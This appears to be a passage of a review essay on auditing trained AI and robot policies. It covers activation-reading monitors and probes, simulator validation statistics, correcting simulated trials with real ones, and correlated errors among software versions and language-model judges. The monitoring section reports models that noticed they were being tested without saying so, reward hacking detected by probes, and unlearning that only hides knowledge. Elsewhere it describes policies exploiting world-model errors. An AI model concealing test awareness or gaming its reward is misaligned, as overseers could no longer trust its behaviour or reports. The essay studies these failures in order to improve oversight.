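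*Co-rewarding* (2025) shows that self-training does not always need labels. Its method also rewards agreement between answers to a problem and answers to a rephrased version of it. On three Qwen models trained on the same mathematics problems, majority voting eventually became much less accurate, while this method stayed stable without outside labels. Tricks that depend on a question's wording are less likely to survive rephrasing, but a misconception about the mathematics itself could easily survive it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that methods that repair majority voting reduce the model's tendency to confirm its own errors, but the reward still depends on its own answers.

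### Reading a model's internal activity

An auditor that reads only a policy's outputs may miss what the policy has worked out. Language models' written reasoning has provided some of that information, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. This makes it more urgent to monitor *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

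*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into ordinary language. One copy of the audited model turns an activation into a description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had worked out that it was being tested but had not said so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

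This is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted. It has one advantage over training on human answers: the reward depends on the activation, not on what a person would believe, so it does not directly favour a human simulator. But the training does not explicitly reward a faithful description, so the two copies could in principle converge on wording that carries the right information between them and misleads a human reader.

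Other monitors use *probes*, small classifiers that look for a particular pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model earns reward by cheating, which probes can detect as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The signal could be a useful alarm, but it does not by itself prove that the model recognises what it is doing as cheating.

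In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors from a model's own neurons without further training. The detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they examined for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead, so an auditor who only asked the model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

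Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

### Sharing knowledge without sharing judgement

An auditor's verdict depends on the facts it has and the standard it applies to them. It can take facts from the policy without adopting the standard of the policy or of the judge that trained the policy. Knowledge and judgement can diverge within a single model. The policy that answered 0 to every problem still produced right answers in its reasoning, and the Llama model that learned to say "I don't know" about the capitals of former states could still name most of them. In both cases, training had changed what the policy said more than what it knew, and an auditor with access to that knowledge and an outside standard could have detected the difference.

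Facts that a developer can record directly, such as sensor readings and planned movements, are the easiest to share. A separately built auditor can receive the delivery robot's wheel readings and determine independently whether the ramp is icy. CheckVLA's verifier uses the policy's planned movements in roughly this way.

The policy's internal conclusions are harder to share, because someone has to interpret them. A probe trained on labelled examples can apply a standard set by people, but people can label only the cases they understand. The vault example shows how a reporter trained on those cases could fail on the rest. A translator made from a copy of the policy needs no such labels, but it may inherit the policy's misconceptions. Checking its findings by other methods, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, reduces that risk.

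Access to the policy's knowledge cannot reveal facts that the policy lacks. If the robot's recordings contain no trace of the locked gate in the loading bay, the developer cannot learn about the gate from the robot's activations or from an honest reporter, and will have to inspect the loading bay.

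## The case for relying on measured outcomes

Anyone who walks to the loading bay will find the gate locked, whatever the world model predicts. The last of the four views starts from cases like this. It holds that how often an auditor's verdicts have matched later outcomes matters more than who built the auditor and what data they used.

Suppose two companies each audit a delivery robot before release. The first uses the model that trained the robot's policy, which predicts that 95% of trips will succeed. It also sends the finished robot on 100 real trips, and 80 succeed. The second company builds a separate auditor from different recordings, gets a prediction of 85%, and makes no real trips. The first company now knows that its auditor overestimates the success rate by roughly 15 percentage points. The second has reason to expect that its auditor's errors differ from the trainer's, but it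 doesn't know how large they are.

The real trips are an *external anchor*, a measurement of the outcome that does not come from the models under test. A policy cannot exploit prediction errors here because the outcome is measured, not predicted. It can still mislead whoever records the outcome, as happened with the tampered camera in the vault example.

Some of the methods behind the other views already rely on outside evidence. Ha and Schmidhuber needed outside results to choose their settings, as did the HaWMPO team, and DeepSeek's proof verifier needed mathematicians' grades.

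### How closely simulators match real robots

To validate a simulator, researchers run the same policies in it and on a robot, ideally from the same starting scenes, and compare the success rates. They usually report two numbers. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when the two sets of success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy i, it takes the largest true gap between i and any policy j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages over all n policies:

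MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |R(i) − R(j)| · w(i, j),

where R is the real success rate and w(i, j) is 1 if the simulator misorders the pair and 0 if not. A perfect ranking scores 0.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to follow robot commands, and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot. The tests covered five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. More than 1,600 real trials showed that the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated all of their success rates.

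The team then edited the opening images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and rebuilt those scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would reduce performance the most and a soft toy the least. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, but these figures compare conditions for a single policy, not different policies.

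In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, Chen, Leavitt and colleagues (2026) at Runway, a video-generation company, tested eight policies for a single robot arm. They generated 1,450 simulated attempts and had about ten people rate the progress in each. The ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with real results from RoboArena, a robot benchmark, and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.033. They interpret the MMRV as showing that even the worst ranking error is negligible. But MMRV is an average across policies, and a single misordered pair 13 points apart among the eight would produce the same number. Runway does say that the policies its model misordered performed similarly, and that the study tested rankings, not absolute success rates. The company has a commercial interest in the result.

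Other teams report similar agreement. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested four policies and ran over 1,000 real trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared finished and half-trained versions of four kinds of policy. For WoVR+, the successor to WoVR, Jiang and colleagues ran 120 simulated and 120 real attempts for each of two policies on three tasks. *PrimeSim* (2026) used LIBERO's conventional physics simulator as the reference instead of a real robot.

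| Study | What it compared | Reference | Correlation | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics team | One policy under changed conditions | Real robot | 0.86 | MMRV 0.06 |
| Chen and colleagues (Runway) | 8 policies | Real robot | 0.95 | MMRV 0.033 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 policies, 3 tasks | Real robot | 0.94 on average | MMRV 0.044 |
| Wang and colleagues | Versions of 4 kinds of policy, 4 tasks | Real robot | 0.85 to 0.99 | Not given |
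| Jiang and colleagues | 2 policies, 3 tasks | Real robot | 0.97 | Not given |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies | Physics simulator | 0.99 | None |

The simulators err in different directions. The Veo simulator underrated policies, while Wang and colleagues' simulator slightly overrated them on three of four tasks. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really are, although that comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task. A developer therefore cannot apply one simulator's correction to another.

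### Why a high correlation is not enough

Suppose eight policies have real success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 80%, and a simulator predicts each one exactly. A ninth policy, trained inside the simulator, succeeds 60% of the time in reality but 90% of the time in the simulator. Across all nine policies, the correlation is 0.93 and the MMRV is 0.056, about as good as the published figures. Yet the simulator overrates the ninth policy by 30 percentage points and ranks it above two better policies.

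If the developer had validated the simulator on the first eight alone, the correlation would have been 1. Policies trained elsewhere run into the simulator's errors only by accident, but training inside it rewards a policy for exploiting them.

Most of the policies in these studies were trained outside the simulator that evaluated them. Wang and colleagues built their simulator for both training and evaluation, and showed that demonstrations recorded in it were about as useful for training as real ones. One type of policy scored 87.9% after learning only from simulated demonstrations and 90.3% after learning only from real ones. But the policies in their correlation test had all learned from real data. Jiang and colleagues ran their comparison before they began reinforcement learning in simulation.

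WorldGym's results suggest that a change in a policy's behaviour can turn a model's underestimates into overestimates. Quevedo and colleagues first tested a policy called OpenVLA, whose attempts were part of WorldGym's training data, on four groups of LIBERO tasks. WorldGym underrated the policy on every group but ranked the groups correctly. They then made three noisy versions of the policy by adding random noise to its actions, and these versions nearly always failed. WorldGym overrated all three but still ranked them correctly.

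| Policy | True success rate | Success rate in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four groups | 66.5% | 42% |
| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The ranking holds within each test but apparently not across tests. WorldGym gave the slightly noisy policy a higher score than the original, though the noisy policy's true success rate was 57 points lower. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the two scores could be due to chance, but the scores clearly don't reflect the true gap. This happened with random noise, which doesn't steer a policy toward the simulator's errors as training does.

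*PrimeSim* contains the most direct test so far. The paper took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it for 200 steps of reinforcement learning entirely inside the paper's own world model. A separate classifier labeled success from the generated images. The paper then measured the policy in the LIBERO simulator, which provides the true position of every object.

| | LIBERO simulator | PrimeSim's estimate |
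|---|---|---|
| Before training in PrimeSim | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| After training in PrimeSim | 73.2% | 71.9% |

The estimate was slightly too low both before and after training, so there is no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the model. This is good evidence that a simulator can still be used to judge a policy optimised inside it. However, the training was deliberately short, and in Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments the judge's score and true quality rose together at first and diverged later. The result also may not hold for other world models. A second world model, tested in the same study as the first, had a correlation of 0.91 across the eight fixed policies, but its estimates for the three best were 12 to 18 points too low.

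No published study appears to have made this comparison systematically on a physical robot. PrimeSim tested both training and evaluation only in simulation, and it describes the physical case as open and as the most important gap in the work.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer can make use of a biased simulator by measuring its bias. The method needs n *paired* trials, each run once on the robot and once in the simulator from the same starting conditions, and N further trials in the simulator alone. The corrected estimate is

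average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs.

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trips. The developer also runs 50 pairs:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | 33 | 8 |
| **Simulated failure** | 1 | 8 |

The robot succeeded on 34 of the 50 real trips and 41 of the 50 simulated ones, so the average difference is −7/50, or −14 points, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 14 = 66%. The real trips alone would have given 68%, with a standard error of 6.6 points, compared with 5.8 points for the corrected estimate. The developer would have needed about 65 real trips to match that precision without the simulator.

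The saving is modest because the average difference is estimated from only 50 pairs. A million simulated trips would reduce the standard error only to 5.7 points. To reduce it further, the developer needs more pairs or a simulator that predicts more individual trips correctly.

Simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real results do. With standard deviations σr for real results and σs for simulated ones, and a correlation of ρ between them across the pairs,

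variance of (real − simulated) = σr² + σs² − 2ρσrσs.

If the two standard deviations are equal, this variance is smaller than σr² only when ρ exceeds 0.5. Here ρ is the correlation across one policy's attempts, whereas simulator developers usually report the correlation across policies. A simulator can rank whole policies almost perfectly and still predict poorly which of one policy's attempts will fail.

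*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this method called SureSim. It applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that combines a few trustworthy measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The study used a conventional physics simulator, but the mathematics is the same for a learned one.

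In one experiment, a team took a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on other objects. They scored 60 objects both on the robot and in simulation, and up to 700 more in simulation only. Adding the simulated scores narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, so the same precision required over 25% fewer real trials. Real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was just over 20%. When the team tested that policy from a different set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

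The guarantee does not depend on the simulator being accurate, but the pairs must be a random sample of the conditions that the developer cares about, and the extra simulations must cover the same conditions in the same proportions. Even carefully paired trips along a dry corridor, for example, cannot show how the policy would perform on an icy ramp. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate these requirements. They treated 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, as the whole real world and drew the extra objects from an online collection of 3D models.

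The method suits a policy trained inside the simulator, provided that the pairs use the *finished* policy. If the simulator overrated the untrained policy by 5 points and overrates the trained one by 30, subtracting 5 will leave most of the error. In the extreme case, the policy exploits the simulator so thoroughly that every simulated trial succeeds. The corrected estimate is then

100% + (real success rate − 100%) = real success rate.

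The simulator contributes nothing, but it does no harm either.

### Using real trials to repair the model

Real trials can also improve the model. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a world model that predicts both the next frames and whether the task has succeeded. They trained it on successful attempts and near misses, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup, because existing models often showed near misses as successes. They then trained a policy inside the model, ran that policy on a real robot, added the new recordings to the model's training data, and retrained the policy from its original starting point.

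| Policy | Placing a cup | Pushing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in the model | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| After the first round | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| After the second round | 50.0% | 53.3% |

In 30 real attempts at each of two tasks, total successes rose from 12 out of 60 to 23 and then 31. The second increase could be partly luck, but the overall gain is too large for luck to explain.

The first round also produced a clear case of model exploitation. The policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model wrongly predicted the results of that movement. Recordings of the movement on the real robot exposed the error and corrected the model, and the next policy did not learn the movement. Another policy might exploit a different error, though, and recordings used to correct the model can no longer serve as a fresh test of it.

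Other results also suggest that a small amount of real data can help substantially. In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), policies trained in a general world model reached an average success rate of 57.1%. Adapting the model with 500 attempts at the target tasks raised that to 66.0%. Reinforcement learning in the benchmark itself reached only 58.8%, with about 2,500 attempts.

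The choice of attempts also matters. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 484 simulated attempts that had definitely failed. A world model trained on the official data rated about 80% of them as likely successes and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes. The researchers made small changes to successful demonstrations, such as loosening the grip or releasing the object early, then ran the altered versions and recorded the outcomes. Training on the results reduced the 80% to between 30% and 43% across four repetitions. When the researchers matched the number of failures, the model learned to tell success from failure much better from the altered demonstrations than from the policy's own fresh failures.

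On a real robot arm, the share of failures that the model predicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%. But in the simulated test, the share of successes that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures.

Measured outcomes can also train the auditor. In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a learned judge choose between short action sequences from imagined video, so that a policy could learn from the best ones. They then trained an auditor on cases that the judge had scored highly but that turned out poorly when executed. The auditor could veto similar choices. The policy's success rate was 74.8% without the auditor and 76.25% with it. The gain is small, and the auditor can recognise only the kinds of overrating found in its recorded outcomes.

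Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed RENEW for situations in which real trials are too expensive or dangerous. It shows a person two imagined clips and asks which is more physically realistic. The question must not be which clip does the task better, since a person might then prefer the robot that takes a short cut through the wall. Let ℓ(A) be the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step in clip A. The model's implied chance that a person will prefer A to B is

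P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

If the clip with the shortcut has ℓ = −2 and the legitimate clip has ℓ = −4, the implied chance that a person prefers the legitimate clip is only 12%. When the person does prefer it, training makes the legitimate steps more probable and the shortcut less probable.

RENEW directs its questions to cases where several copies of the model disagree most. With 1,600 answers, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were chosen evenly. Without this targeting, a model that learned from scratch needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

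The answers came from a program with access to the true rules of the maze, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer. People easily notice a robot passing through a wall, but they would probably be much worse at judging whether a wet glass slides two centimetres too far. RENEW may also miss an error shared by all the copies, because it rarely queries predictions that seem certain.

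### What a limited number of trials can prove

Each real trial is convincing, but developers rarely have many. With 20 real attempts per task, as *UniW(A)M* (2026) points out, one extra success changes the success rate by five percentage points, so small differences between policies are weak evidence that one is better. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for ten trials, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

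For safety, the usual question is what a developer can conclude after seeing no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean trials, or five weeks at AutoEval's 850 a day. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take the same station nearly ten years. A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

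Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred attempts with one cup on one table provide little evidence of how the policy will perform in other people's kitchens. The count also applies to only one version of the policy, so strictly it restarts at zero after every update.

An auditor's miss rate is hard to measure because only failures provide evidence about it. If a robot fails 1% of the time, 300 real trials will contain about three failures. Even if the auditor catches all three, its miss rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, because an auditor that misses 63% of failures still has about a 5% chance of catching three out of three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). As training makes the policy safer, the developer has fewer failures to check the auditor against.

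The paired correction still has this problem. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 300 pairs, they could still disagree about 1% of the time, and those cases might all be failures that the simulator misses. Running a million simulated trials without a failure would not lower that 1%.

The danger of physical tests pushes developers back towards simulation for the failures that matter most. The Gemini Robotics team says that testing safety on hardware is often "simply infeasible" because the tests could endanger people, the robot and its surroundings. It used the Veo simulator to look for unsafe behaviour instead. A language model proposed scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as a request to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe, and the team ran the policy in generated video of each scene. The team then reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour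 on a real robot.

Real trials are much better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out. If the simulator shows a robot closing a laptop on a pair of scissors, the team can set up that scene with a broken laptop and see whether the robot does it. But to learn how many dangers the simulator missed, the team would need to run the many real trials it was trying to avoid.

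## Do separately built models make different mistakes?

A developer who cannot run enough real trials to find the dangers a simulator misses may build a second model to look for them, assuming it will be right where the simulator is wrong. Engineers tested that assumption on ordinary software in the 1980s, and researchers have since tested it on language models.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

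In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote settles any disagreement. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, but instead of taking a vote, the system disconnected after a preset delay if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Advocates of N-version programming assumed that the programs' failures would be unrelated, so two would rarely fail together. Some, including one who suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists, concluded that the individual programs need not be very reliable.

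Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

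The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same case is

1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ · Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. With the 27 measured failure rates, this predicts that two or more programs will fail together in about 127 cases in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and in two of those cases eight programs failed. Writing the programs in different places did little to prevent shared failures. Two Irvine programs failed in all 71 cases where one Virginia program failed.

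Some of these programs had the same fault. A program can check whether three radar points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees, an error the specification did not cause. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every case where the second did.

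Voting still reduced failures a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority vote of three programs, averaged over all possible trios, would fail on about 37 cases in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a developer with one trio could not count on the average gain.

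### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections and answers them one by one.

The critics blamed a "casual programming process", too little testing and a task too small to allow much diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs' failure rates were lower than any the critics had published for their own experiments. The critics' flight-control study had a longer, 64-page specification, but it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

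The critics also said that identical faults had been rare in their study. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same case, so this doesn't show that failures were independent, which the study never tested. A NASA experiment with 20 programs did test for independence and also rejected it.

Another objection was that a vote gives a wrong result only if most of the programs give the *same* wrong answer. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. As for the use of students, one participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and the failures of that participant's program still coincided with those of a program written by a student who had none.

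The reply is convincing on independence, but the tenfold excess may not apply to other software. According to Bishop, the missile task could be close to a worst case because it combines many conditions with a logical OR. If one condition is true, the output is true even if the program gets another condition wrong. Mistakes in two programs therefore become visible in the same cases, when every other condition is false. Suppose this happens in a fraction P₀ of cases, and the programs make internal errors independently at rates a and b. They then fail visibly at rates aP₀ and bP₀, and fail together at a rate of abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent.

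Later experiments had less of this masking but still found shared failures. The average trio in the NASA experiment was only about four times as reliable as a single program. In a flight-control experiment with much more thorough testing, the improvement was about thirteenfold.

### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even when the teams share nothing except the task. Imagine all the programs that teams might write for it, and let θ(x) be the proportion that would fail on case x. Two programs drawn separately from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases that arise in use gives

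P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction under independence, and the second is the variance in difficulty across cases, which is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose two programs each have a 10% chance of failing on the same hard 10% of cases and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of all cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one case in 10,000. But both fail on 1% of the hard cases, which is one case in 1,000 overall, ten times as many. This is because a case where the first program fails must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing on it is 10% rather than 1%.

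This model assumes that both teams find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance can be smaller than the variance. It can even be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose each method has its own hard cases, again 10% of the total with a 10% chance of failure. If the two sets of hard cases do not overlap, the programs never fail together. If half of each set overlaps, they fail together once in 2,000 cases, still five times the independent rate. They do as well as independent programs only if the overlap is no larger than chance would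 produce, which here is a tenth of each set.

Bishop describes a real case of negative correlation in two reactor protection programs. Faults in one program always produced a 1 instead of a 0, and faults in the other always produced a 0 instead of a 1, so one of the two was always right. The negative correlation was unplanned, and it is hard to see how anyone could have planned it.

Debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. If two teams fix the faults that the same tests expose, both programs keep the faults those tests miss. The critics' flight-control study offers slight evidence of this. There was one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and another among only five faults that later tests exposed, although six more that people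 found by reading the code were all different.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of results, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

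Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Many questions have one tempting wrong option, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share a mistake. But some pairs are hard to explain this way. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

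More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In the first set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models agreed about 13 points more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. The effects were closer in size in the second set, where a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared architecture 8 and higher accuracy 5.

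Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that removes chance agreement:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

In a simple version of the measure, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually do so on 91%, the measure is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

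They then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Having a different model mark the answers therefore does not remove the problem if that model is similar to the one being marked. In a separate experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less alike.

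### How many auditors a panel is worth

If one extra judge is not enough, a developer can poll several. The *effective number of auditors* says how many fully independent ones would give the same precision. Suppose each of k judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² · [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

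n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority view counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth

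9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

Adding more judges with the same error correlation could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

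Ambiguous sentences could explain part of the correlation, but even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. By a similar calculation, ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent people across three datasets, although that estimate treats people as interchangeable.

The effective number describes the precision of an average, and it does not give the chance that an auditor misses what the trainer missed. That chance also depends on how often each judge errs. If judge A is wrong at rate a and judge B at rate b, the definition of correlation gives

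P(B wrong | A wrong) = b + ρ · √[b(1 − b)(1 − a)/a].

Kohli's judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average. With a correlation of 0.39, a second judge would also be wrong on about 59% of the cases the first got wrong.

Two later studies found a similar dependence between judges. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven model families with three prompts each to check facts about products in an online shop. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The panel still outperformed each of its members, and an expert who checked 100 of its unanimous verdicts overturned none, whereas 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong in Kohli's experiment. A panel with a low effective number of judges can therefore be useful, especially on a task where its members are usually right.

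In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, made ten judges, which together were worth 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different developers (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. By the formula above, a second frontier judge would be wrong on about 60% of the cases the first got wrong, compared with 8% of all cases.

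### Judges of a different kind

These panels consist entirely of language models that write out their answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared such judges with two *decision models*, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of answers, reports a probability for each and writes no text.

The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets, and looked up the verdicts of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to comparable items. For the Decider's most confident errors, the observed figure was 86.5% and the expected figure was 47.9%.

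People had often disagreed about these items too, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But sending Jev's low-confidence verdicts to a language model would have improved accuracy little, because the errors that both would make were among Jev's high-confidence verdicts, which would not have been sent.

TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. The Decider is adapted from the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and its released training code uses an OpenAI model to label synthetic examples. One of the language-model judges was from the same family as that OpenAI model. Two judges can therefore look different and still have learned from related sources.

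### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up another model's traits even from data that never mentions them, which Cloud and colleagues named *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student had the same starting weights, but not when their starting weights differed.

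A simplified calculation shows why shared weights could matter. Let the teacher's weights be the student's plus a small change Δ, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs for some prompt respond to changes in the weights. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's, as measured by squared error, moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is

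Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step cannot move the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student towards it. A student that started from other weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Later experiments have weakened the condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. It also finds that the effect does not require LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only small additions to a model, although the earlier paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students may also pick up traits merely related to the teacher's.

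These experiments suggest that a developer should keep the outputs of both the trainer and the policy out of the auditor's training data, even when those outputs look harmless. However, a fondness for cats is very different from a failure to notice spills, and none of the experiments shows a blind spot passing between a trainer and an auditor through unrelated data.

### Which separations help

The language-model studies changed one thing about the judges at a time, more or less, and measured what happened to their errors.

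| What differs between the judges | Effect on their errors |
|---|---|
| Prompt | No measurable effect on one dataset (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Random seed used in training | Correlation of 0.36–0.39, against 0.24 between different models (Hossain and colleagues) |
| Model family | Correlation of 0.39 across families, 0.44 within them (Kohli) |
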